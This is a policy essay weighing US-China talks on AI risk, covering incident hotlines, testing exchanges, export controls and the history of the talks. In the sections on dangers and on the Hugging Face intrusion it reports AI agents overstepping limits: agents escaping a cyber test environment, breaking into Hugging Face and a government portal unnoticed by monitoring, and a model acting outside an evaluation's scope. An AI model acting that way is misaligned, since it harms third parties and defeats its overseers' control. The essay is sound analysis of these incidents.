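# Whether the United States Should Talk to China About AI Safety

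## What the two sides are arguing about

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have talked, with one long interruption, about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries lead the world in AI and are each other's main rivals in it. Americans disagree about whether the talks are wise. Advocates of official talks think an AI disaster could hit both countries, whoever caused it. Opponents expect Beijing to gain prestige, information and time while giving up little. Others accept talks only if the scope is narrow, or if Washington keeps up economic pressure meanwhile. People in China disagree too, and some there suspect that "AI safety" is a new name for containing China.

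By early December 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had met three times that year and were days away from a fourth meeting. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, defended this diplomacy, saying that Washington was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). So the American argument is now about how far existing talks should go.

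### Five things that engagement can mean

Engagement, in the broad sense, means any deliberate exchange with China on AI risk. The term covers at least five different activities, and a person can support one and oppose another without contradiction.

Track II is the mildest form of dialogue, in which scholars, scientists and former officials meet unofficially. If serving officials sit in, diplomats call it Track 1.5. These meetings commit no government to anything, so a legislator who thinks a summit rewards Beijing with status could still accept them. Private contact has limits, though. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its powerful new model Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor noted in May 2026.

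Official dialogue, or Track I, means talks between government delegations. The current dialogue grew out of trade diplomacy. China's commerce ministry placed the first session within a round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Someone may support such a dialogue and still oppose an incident channel, which is an agreed way for one government to alert the other to a serious AI accident or attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the text defines an "incident" (such as a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash) and who would staff each end of the channel. Wu was not opposing the channel, but a supporter of dialogue who got no good answer might oppose it, fearing that a vague duty to report would oblige Washington to describe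 weaknesses in American systems to a rival.

Sharing testing practices involves more technical detail than using an incident hotline, which lets officials report that something has gone wrong. In a testing exchange, experts explain how they look for dangerous abilities in a model before its release, and some of that knowledge might help whoever builds the next model. Someone who mainly fears theft could therefore accept the hotline and refuse the exchange.

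Binding limits are commitments that restrict what either side may build, train or deploy. They usually raise the problem of verification, or how each side can check that the other is keeping its word. The Trump administration is the clearest case of supporting shared practices while rejecting binding limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Later that month Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

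The line between shared practice and binding limits is blurry. In a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system. A list of good habits would be shared practice, but it would become a binding limit if each government promised to enforce it. Limits also differ, so a person can want a human to decide on every nuclear launch and still oppose any cap on the training of commercial models.

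### The dangers at issue

Four dangers come up again and again, and the five kinds of engagement do not help equally with all of them.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. A modest version has already happened. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, another American company, acknowledged that its agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. People disagree about how much worse such episodes could become.

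Non-state misuse is the use of AI by terrorists, criminals or other private actors, for example to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Bessent put this danger first when he announced the talks in May, telling CNBC that the aim was to keep "nonstate actors" from getting the models. Of the four dangers, this is politically the easiest because neither government has to accuse the other of anything.

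Another danger is the use of AI in military command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than an adversary. Under wartime pressure, commanders might come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions stay with people. Liao conceded that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking, which makes the danger harder to plan for.

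The fourth danger is an accident that the other side mistakes for an attack. American AI agents could stray into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's strayed into Australia's portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A country can do a lot alone about the first two dangers by securing its own laboratories and testing its own models, but it cannot by itself make a foreign government believe its explanation, which is why even cautious people tend to treat the incident channel separately.

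### Chips, models and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The lead is how far American frontier models are ahead of Chinese ones, usually stated in months. Many arguments against talks are fundamentally about protecting this lead.

Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run models. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories have openly complained that they have too little compute.

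Export controls are a large part of the reason. These American rules restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The best processor Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200 from the American firm Nvidia, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Newer rules also apply to Chinese organisations that rent computing capacity in data centres abroad.

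Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. An April 2026 White House memo accused Chinese actors of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale" and of stripping out the safety protections in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model. Xi has promoted open-source AI, a broader term for the same approach, to developing countries (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). This matters for the talks because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

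The term "super intelligence", or SI, also causes confusion because the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI, while researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The official "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general. According to the White House fact sheet in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the two leaders agreed on the term, but the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers only to AI.

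### The meetings so far

The Los Angeles Times traced the first three meetings from participants' accounts, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the order of the 2026 summits.

- November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi hold the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: government delegations meet to discuss AI risk.
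- November 2024, Peru: Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025 to spring 2026: the AI talks lapse under the new Trump administration, although Trump and Xi strike a one-year trade deal in South Korea in autumn 2025.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to begin new talks on AI safety.
- September 2026, Washington: they agree on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, shortly after a first session between officials.
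- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: they promise more cooperation on AI, and Bessent afterwards reports an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions.

News reports differ on what the 2024 nuclear statement covers. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which would also rule out software that sorts early warnings. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, says only that the decision to use the weapons will stay with humans. The narrower version is safer to rely on.

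Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says of the interruption that he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. Washington was also rejecting AI rules in international bodies at the time, while Xi campaigned for a world AI organisation, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. The next official round after Shenzhen was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

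### Where Americans stand

People at one end of the debate would refuse official talks. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarised their reasoning for the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 without endorsing it. They see AI as a "winner-takes-all race", so they think the United States must speed up to win. Their strongest argument concerns AI that improves itself. If the first country to build it gains an advantage that keeps compounding, a lead of a few months may be worth more than any hotline. Mehta also said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, but that was out of date by September, when Bessent was co-chairing such talks.

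The administration currently supports talks, with conditions. Days before Shenzhen, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's own Treasury helped draft the new curbs. The reasoning is that talks carry little risk as long as the United States concedes nothing on compute, and that a country in the lead can safely listen. Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, similarly asks for "clear-eyed expectations."

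Others want official contact to become routine, for reasons that don't depend on trusting Beijing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials make the more self-interested argument that Washington would learn something from the talks about China's advances and weak points.

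The most ambitious position is broad cooperation, up to binding limits on both countries. Its best argument is that a sufficiently dangerous system is dangerous whoever owns it, and that a country that stops alone lets the other take the lead. Some Americans want limits at home first. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. Her proposal is aimed at American laboratories, but its supporters have to address what Chinese laboratories would do in the meantime, and a treaty is one possible answer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, considers such a treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

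The two sides do not divide by party. When Semafor asked senators about the planned dialogue in May 2026, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, said the two most powerful countries need some baseline relationship. He was "not opposed" to the dialogue but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft.

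Three senators are too few to show what their parties think, and Lankford was backing a president of his own party. Still, the two Democrats disagree with each other more than Kim disagrees with Lankford. Republicans also differ among themselves, since Lankford's hope for an international agreement is hard to reconcile with Trump's later attack on "globalist regulation".

### What "prudent" and "naive" would have to mean

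Both words easily turn into judgements of character (advocates are soft, opponents are reckless, Beijing is insincere), which don't help anyone decide whether to set up a hotline. The question can be answered only if it is about expected consequences.

On that reading, a particular kind of engagement is prudent if it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes through leaked knowledge and lost time and prestige. The harm it is likely to prevent is the size of a disaster multiplied by how much the talks reduce its probability. Engagement has to be compared with the best available alternative, which might be silence, pressure without talks, or more modest talks. The comparison also has to be based on what people could know when they decided, since a sensible precaution may turn out to have been unnecessary.

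Support for talks is naive if it depends on a belief about consequences that the evidence contradicts, such as the belief that China will keep a promise no one can check, despite its record. Refusing to talk can also be naive, for example if it depends on the belief that a large American lead removes the risk of accidents. Anyone who believes this has to explain why the agents that got into the Australian portal belonged to an American company.

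Motives still matter, but only as evidence of what each government will do. Even if Beijing wants the incident channel mainly for prestige, the channel works if Chinese officials answer a call about an American AI agent that has entered a power grid and believe what they are told. The channel would fail, even with both governments sincere, if the officer on duty had no authority to reply.

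## The case for talks as insurance against a shared catastrophe

Many advocates of official talks with China defend them much as a homeowner defends a fire policy. An AI catastrophe may be unlikely in any one year, but the loss would be enormous and the talks are cheap. For this to be a good reason to talk, four things have to be true:

1. Some AI disasters would hurt both countries, whichever of them caused the disaster.
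2. What the Chinese government does affects how likely such a disaster is, or how bad it gets.
3. Talks can change what the Chinese government does.
4. Talks cost little compared with the loss they might avert.

An opponent needs to refute only one of these. The claim that talks can change Beijing's conduct looks the most exposed.

### How well the premises hold up

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) argued that people can misuse an AI model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, no matter where it was built. An attack could also harm Americans indirectly, without reaching any American computer. Using an example from two academics, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that a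 cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

Accidents short of a catastrophe have already happened on both sides. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. These incidents are good evidence that AI systems go beyond what they were told to do, but much weaker evidence about how bad the worst case would be.

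Beijing's conduct matters to Americans partly because a dangerous user whom an American model turns away can try a Chinese one with weaker safeguards. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite an evaluation in which an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Governments can also affect which models are on the market. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew the one it had just released to the public.

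The same reasoning applies to China. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from China's own companies. This is a guess about Chinese thinking, but if it is right, Beijing has a selfish reason to want to know what American laboratories are doing. The think tank concludes that the talks require shared self-interest but not trust.

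Advocates disagree about how talks would change what Beijing does. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining. Each government would describe how it finds and reduces a particular risk, and each would then act for its own reasons. Their model is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce that policy, while each had its own reasons for following it. This is a problem for the insurance argument. If both leaders would have kept humans in charge anyway, the statement did not prevent a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened, and at most each side learned something about the other.

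On the Brookings view, talks would work almost entirely by giving China information. Chinese officials would learn that they had underestimated a danger, and they would deal with it because they don't want it either. The Center for American Progress proposes starting with a technical briefing on one of OpenAI's accidents, with time for the Chinese side to ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans observe and what they are doing about it is "a huge way to influence China".

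Others would ask for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, would have the governments define red lines, for instance on AI-enabled cyber operations and stolen models. The Center for American Progress wants them to discuss slowing frontier AI development. If both sides kept such commitments, they would avert more harm than an exchange of experience would, but they also raise the problem of verification, which an exchange mostly avoids.

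A small survey suggests that even modest progress might be hard. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful on almost everything. So small a sample, found largely through Kimmel's own contacts, cannot settle anything, but it is a little worrying that the people with experience of official talks with China were more pessimistic.

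The remaining question is what the United States would give up by talking. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. Their paper, *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), insists that common cause on such risks "is not a concession" and that staying away does not make the risk smaller. Some skeptics of AI agreements accept part of this argument. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against any enforceable limit on American companies, but grants that crisis channels would not constrain American AI development. Its concern is that talks could drift toward binding limits, since the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, also began with talks.

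Advocates try to limit the downsides of talks by restricting the agenda. Singer would reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises, and would bar American experts from explaining how they try to make models disclose sensitive data. With rules like these, the direct downsides are probably small. The indirect ones, which involve prestige and lost time, are harder to limit this way, and opponents stress them most.

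### Three ways in which talks could avert harm

Talks could most directly help prevent a catastrophe by making it easier for one government to warn the other. Suppose an AI system from one country does damage in the other without anyone having ordered it. The first country's government finds out, calls the other government, explains what happened and supplies facts that can be checked. The other government then holds off retaliation while it checks them. Bessent had something like this in mind when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

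The idea comes from the Cold War. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. A 1971 agreement extended the idea to accidents with nuclear weapons. Ruhl's modern example is an American drone that loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea. The Pentagon would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended.

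Ruhl concedes that it is hard to know whether such lines work, since most crisis messages are secret and nobody can test how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. His best example involving China dates from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. The call addressed a mistaken fear, though one unrelated to AI.

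Only governments can give this kind of reassurance. A professor can explain how an AI agent might have malfunctioned, but cannot say whether the Pentagon ordered an attack. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan praises Track II meetings but says they cannot replace official contact.

Talks could also help keep dangerous abilities away from non-state actors. A criminal or terrorist has to steal, buy access to or download a capable model, then get past whatever safeguards remain. Governments can put up most of those barriers alone, but talks could let them compare which requests a model should refuse, or pass on a warning about a group that both want to stop. In Kimmel's survey, topics of this sort scored highest on feasibility and value combined.

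The difficulty is open-weight models, which make up most of China's output. MacCarthy and Schonander say that keeping safeguards in such models once users can alter them is an unsolved technical problem, and think the two countries could usefully work on it together. They also advise Washington not to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. That seems right as diplomacy, but it leaves a large gap in the insurance, because the talks would cover how to make open models safer but not whether to restrict their release.

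Finally, talks could help spread better testing. Singer compares such testing to crash tests for cars, but admits the comparison is imperfect because developers keep updating models after release and users keep discovering new abilities in them. Neither country has many common standards. Experts could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before the public gets it. If a Chinese laboratory caught a dangerous fault by adopting a better test, Americans would benefit without any concession from Beijing.

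Sharing safety research may not require talks. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, and it thinks American publication could be worthwhile even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers might build the methods into their own models. If so, much of the benefit is available without a summit. A meeting would still provide a real but smaller gain by letting engineers ask questions and find out which methods the other side actually uses. Publication cannot replace the warning, however, because a paper cannot prevent a misunderstanding.

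### The Hugging Face intrusion

An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of the difficulties a warning would face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of its agents escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, another American company, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to an outside investigation described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

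Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it saw no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Identifying the attacker took longer. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and then announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

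A routine request from OpenAI to Hugging Face helped establish who was behind the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is encouraging that the victim accepted the explanation, but both companies were American, already did business together, and had no reason to think the other was preparing for war.

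### The same accident in a Chinese hospital

Suppose the agents had entered the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and doctors there could no longer open patient records. When asked what the new channel should cover, Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA nearly the same example, an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

The hospital would probably notice first, as Hugging Face did. If events followed the July timetable, the American company would not know for about a week. OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause testing automatically if nobody resolves it, CyberScoop reported. If this works, the company might know before the hospital's technicians understand what is wrong. But the alert depends on the problem being detected, and in July the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

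Chinese investigators would then try to identify the intruder. They might trace the activity to servers in the United States, but the intruder could still be an escaped AI agent, a criminal who had rented the servers, or an American intelligence operation. An American company would hold the records that could show which it was, and the investigators would not have access to them.

For this reason the most useful first call might come from Beijing. In the first days, Washington would not know that an American system had gone astray, so it could not make the call people usually imagine, in which it reports the problem to Beijing. But if Chinese officials asked whether the intruder was American, Washington could have the few companies with sufficiently capable agents search their logs that day. In July, the companies found the answer by chance through a customer request, and a direct question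 should produce one faster.

However, someone in China would have to decide to ask. The hospital would report to the authorities, who might not want to reveal the breach to the government they suspected. The American company would have to tell Washington promptly, even though its lawyers might prefer to wait until the facts were clear, which would take some time. On 29 July, eight days after admitting responsibility, OpenAI was still working with outside advisers to establish what its models had done to other third parties (OpenAI, 2026). An early call would therefore have to include guesses, and a government that later corrected itself might look as though it had lied.

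Patients could be in danger within hours, so the first purpose of a call is to get the agents switched off. How soon the political danger arises depends on what else is happening. In a quiet month Beijing could investigate for several days before accusing anyone. During a confrontation over Taiwan it might not wait, and Ruhl imagines cases in which the two countries have only minutes. A ten-day delay would then make the call useless, however good the telephone line was. The value of the diplomatic channel therefore depends heavily on monitoring inside private companies, which American regulators could improve without talking to China.

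### What an incident channel would need

According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, the details of the channel were still undecided when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The designs that follow are therefore proposals.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. As in the hospital case, a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

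The threshold looks like the hardest of these to get right. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. The Chengdu hospital case would meet Chan's only once something important had stopped working. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it means many more calls and more disclosure to a rival.

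*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, offers a way to soften this choice. It proposes a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notification, and review incidents afterwards. The two sides could report minor intrusions through the routine exchange and keep the urgent line for cases where people are in danger. The reviews would give both sides a regular occasion to correct what they had said in the first confused hours. The proposal is modeled on regular talks between the two militaries about safety at sea, but would also include companies and cybersecurity officials.

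Someone also has to decide how senior an official each message should reach. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Most incidents will be less serious and would stay with the officials on duty. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information that passes through it. Beijing would not report a second breach if an American newspaper had published details of the first.

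### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Talks with China are not worth much as insurance if Beijing can cut them off during a crisis. A contract and a court oblige an insurer to pay, but a foreign government is under no such obligation. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line built for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Beijing had also suspended a hotline the year before, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

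Ruhl replies that unanswered calls are a reason to practise, because the habit of using a line has to form before a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reported that American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, although the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. It is too early to say whether either side will answer the other's calls in a crisis.

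A more convincing reply is that the balloon was China's, so Beijing was embarrassed and answering meant explaining itself. In the hospital case, Washington would be calling to admit a fault and help stop the damage, and Chinese officials would have good reasons to listen. If a Chinese agent shut down a hospital in Ohio, the incentives would be much more like those of 2023. Talks therefore probably insure better against accidents that start in America than against those that start in China. That is less than advocates sometimes promise, but still worth having, given how many of this year's known accidents involved American models.

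A government could also abuse the channel by claiming that a deliberate attack was an accident. The other side would have to judge that claim by whether the intrusion stops, whether the technical details check out, and how many such accidents there have been before.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that insured people take less care. If Washington believed it could always explain an accident away, it might tolerate riskier testing. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent still called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

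This doesn't show that the talks made anyone careless, since Trump had already rejected calls to slow down before the September summit. The talks also give the companies very incomplete protection. A call to Beijing might stop a crisis, but the laboratory would still face consequences at home. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a duty to report such accidents would make them harder to hide.

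Moral hazard seems more likely among politicians. Before the September session, Washington had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank called this insufficient. Kimmel, who supports talks, also warns that both governments may want to be seen talking while doing nothing. A president could point to the dialogue whenever someone asked for stricter rules on American laboratories. The best protection is probably to make the domestic reporting duty a condition of opening the channel, so that the government has to act at home before it can claim the talks offer protection.

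## What official talks on AI have produced since 2024

The insurance argument depends on talks changing what Beijing does, and two and a half years of official contact offer a first test. So far the two governments have produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, an agreement to keep meeting, a promise to set up an incident channel, and an understanding on military AI that appears in American accounts but not in the Chinese one. That is little, and it is hard to interpret because the governments have held only two confirmed working sessions on AI, more than two years apart.

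### Geneva, May 2024

At Woodside, Biden and Xi authorised the first official dialogue on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, and the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission.

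The Americans wanted to talk about safety, including the danger of an AI system escaping its operators' control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which the Chinese government sees as an attempt to hold China back.

A day later, both governments were polite about the meeting but criticized each other. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" but added, without giving details, that it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said in a post that it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*. The post supports the attendees' account at least on export controls. Both governments accepted that AI carries risks, but they issued no joint statement and agreed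 on no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, has since offered two explanations. He thinks Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they did not share the American preoccupation with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so found loss of control "a bit abstract". Which explanation is closer to the truth matters because evidence of real accidents, like the Hugging Face intrusion, could persuade officials who find a danger abstract. It would be much less likely to persuade officials who suspect a trap, and they might even see it as part of the trap.

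Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and says each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda. This is the most hopeful diagnosis, since diplomats can fix an agenda more easily than distrust.

### Who should have been in the room

The delegations were also badly matched. China's foreign ministry coordinates AI policy through its arms control department, but it sent its North America specialists to lead in Geneva. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk.

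Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* describes a wider problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the officials who know how to test AI models tend not to be the ones with power. Most of the American government's testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies give the center their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic.

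China's internet regulator already requires developers to register and test models before release, so it would be a natural partner for an exchange on testing. But it has focused mostly on political content, though it has recently begun to look at cyberattacks and loss of control. Sheehan also doubts that it has much experience discussing technical matters with foreign officials.

Asia Society argues that the main reason the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president was that generalists staffed it. This seems overstated. Sullivan found the incoming Trump team uninterested, and a few more engineers in Geneva would probably not have changed that. Weak staffing is a better explanation for why there was no second session in the eight months Biden remained in office after Geneva.

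The people leading the talks in 2026 are better matched. Sheehan thought Bessent's most logical counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, with whom he already negotiates on trade. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped set up the dialogue. These senior officials know each other and can get decisions from their leaders. However, China's finance ministry has little direct role in AI policy and the US Treasury has traditionally had a small one, so the gap in expertise may have grown. Much depends on whether both sides bring their AI testers.

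### The sentence on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed, in a single sentence, that people need to "maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The sentence does not mention AI and covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves open whether software may detect launches, sort targets or recommend a response, so a president with only a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still formally be in control.

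The statement affirms a need but sets out no procedure and does not oblige either government to do anything in particular. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check that a person is making the decisions, and neither has publicly reported changing anything in its nuclear forces as a result of the statement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants the two countries to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. His views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese experts by the newsletter aisafetychina.

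The same newsletter credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the statement. The dialogue did come first, but the summaries of it that SecurityWeek quotes do not mention nuclear weapons, so the leaders may have reached their agreement some other way. Sullivan calls the agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two countries could agree on something to do with AI. That seems fair, although they chose a subject on which neither had to give up much.

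### Why the Trump administration changed its mind

For more than a year after Trump returned to office, his administration dealt with China on AI mainly through arguments about chips. Then, in spring 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from general release. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems.

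Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's trip to Beijing in May. Some independent evidence supports their account of China's alarm. On the eve of the summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI risks were growing and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world in managing them.

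Bessent probably ended up running the AI talks because he was already running the trade talks, but by then the Treasury was also worried about the security of American banks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent told CNBC the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to close security holes and would move on to smaller ones.

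Besides fear, the American lead in AI helps explain the talks. In the same interview, Bessent said he did not think the discussions would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spread them to the world. Mythos gave the administration a reason to worry and also proof of a lead that made talking feel safe. If the lead matters as much as the worry, American interest in talks could fade as Chinese laboratories catch up, which is when their models would be most dangerous.

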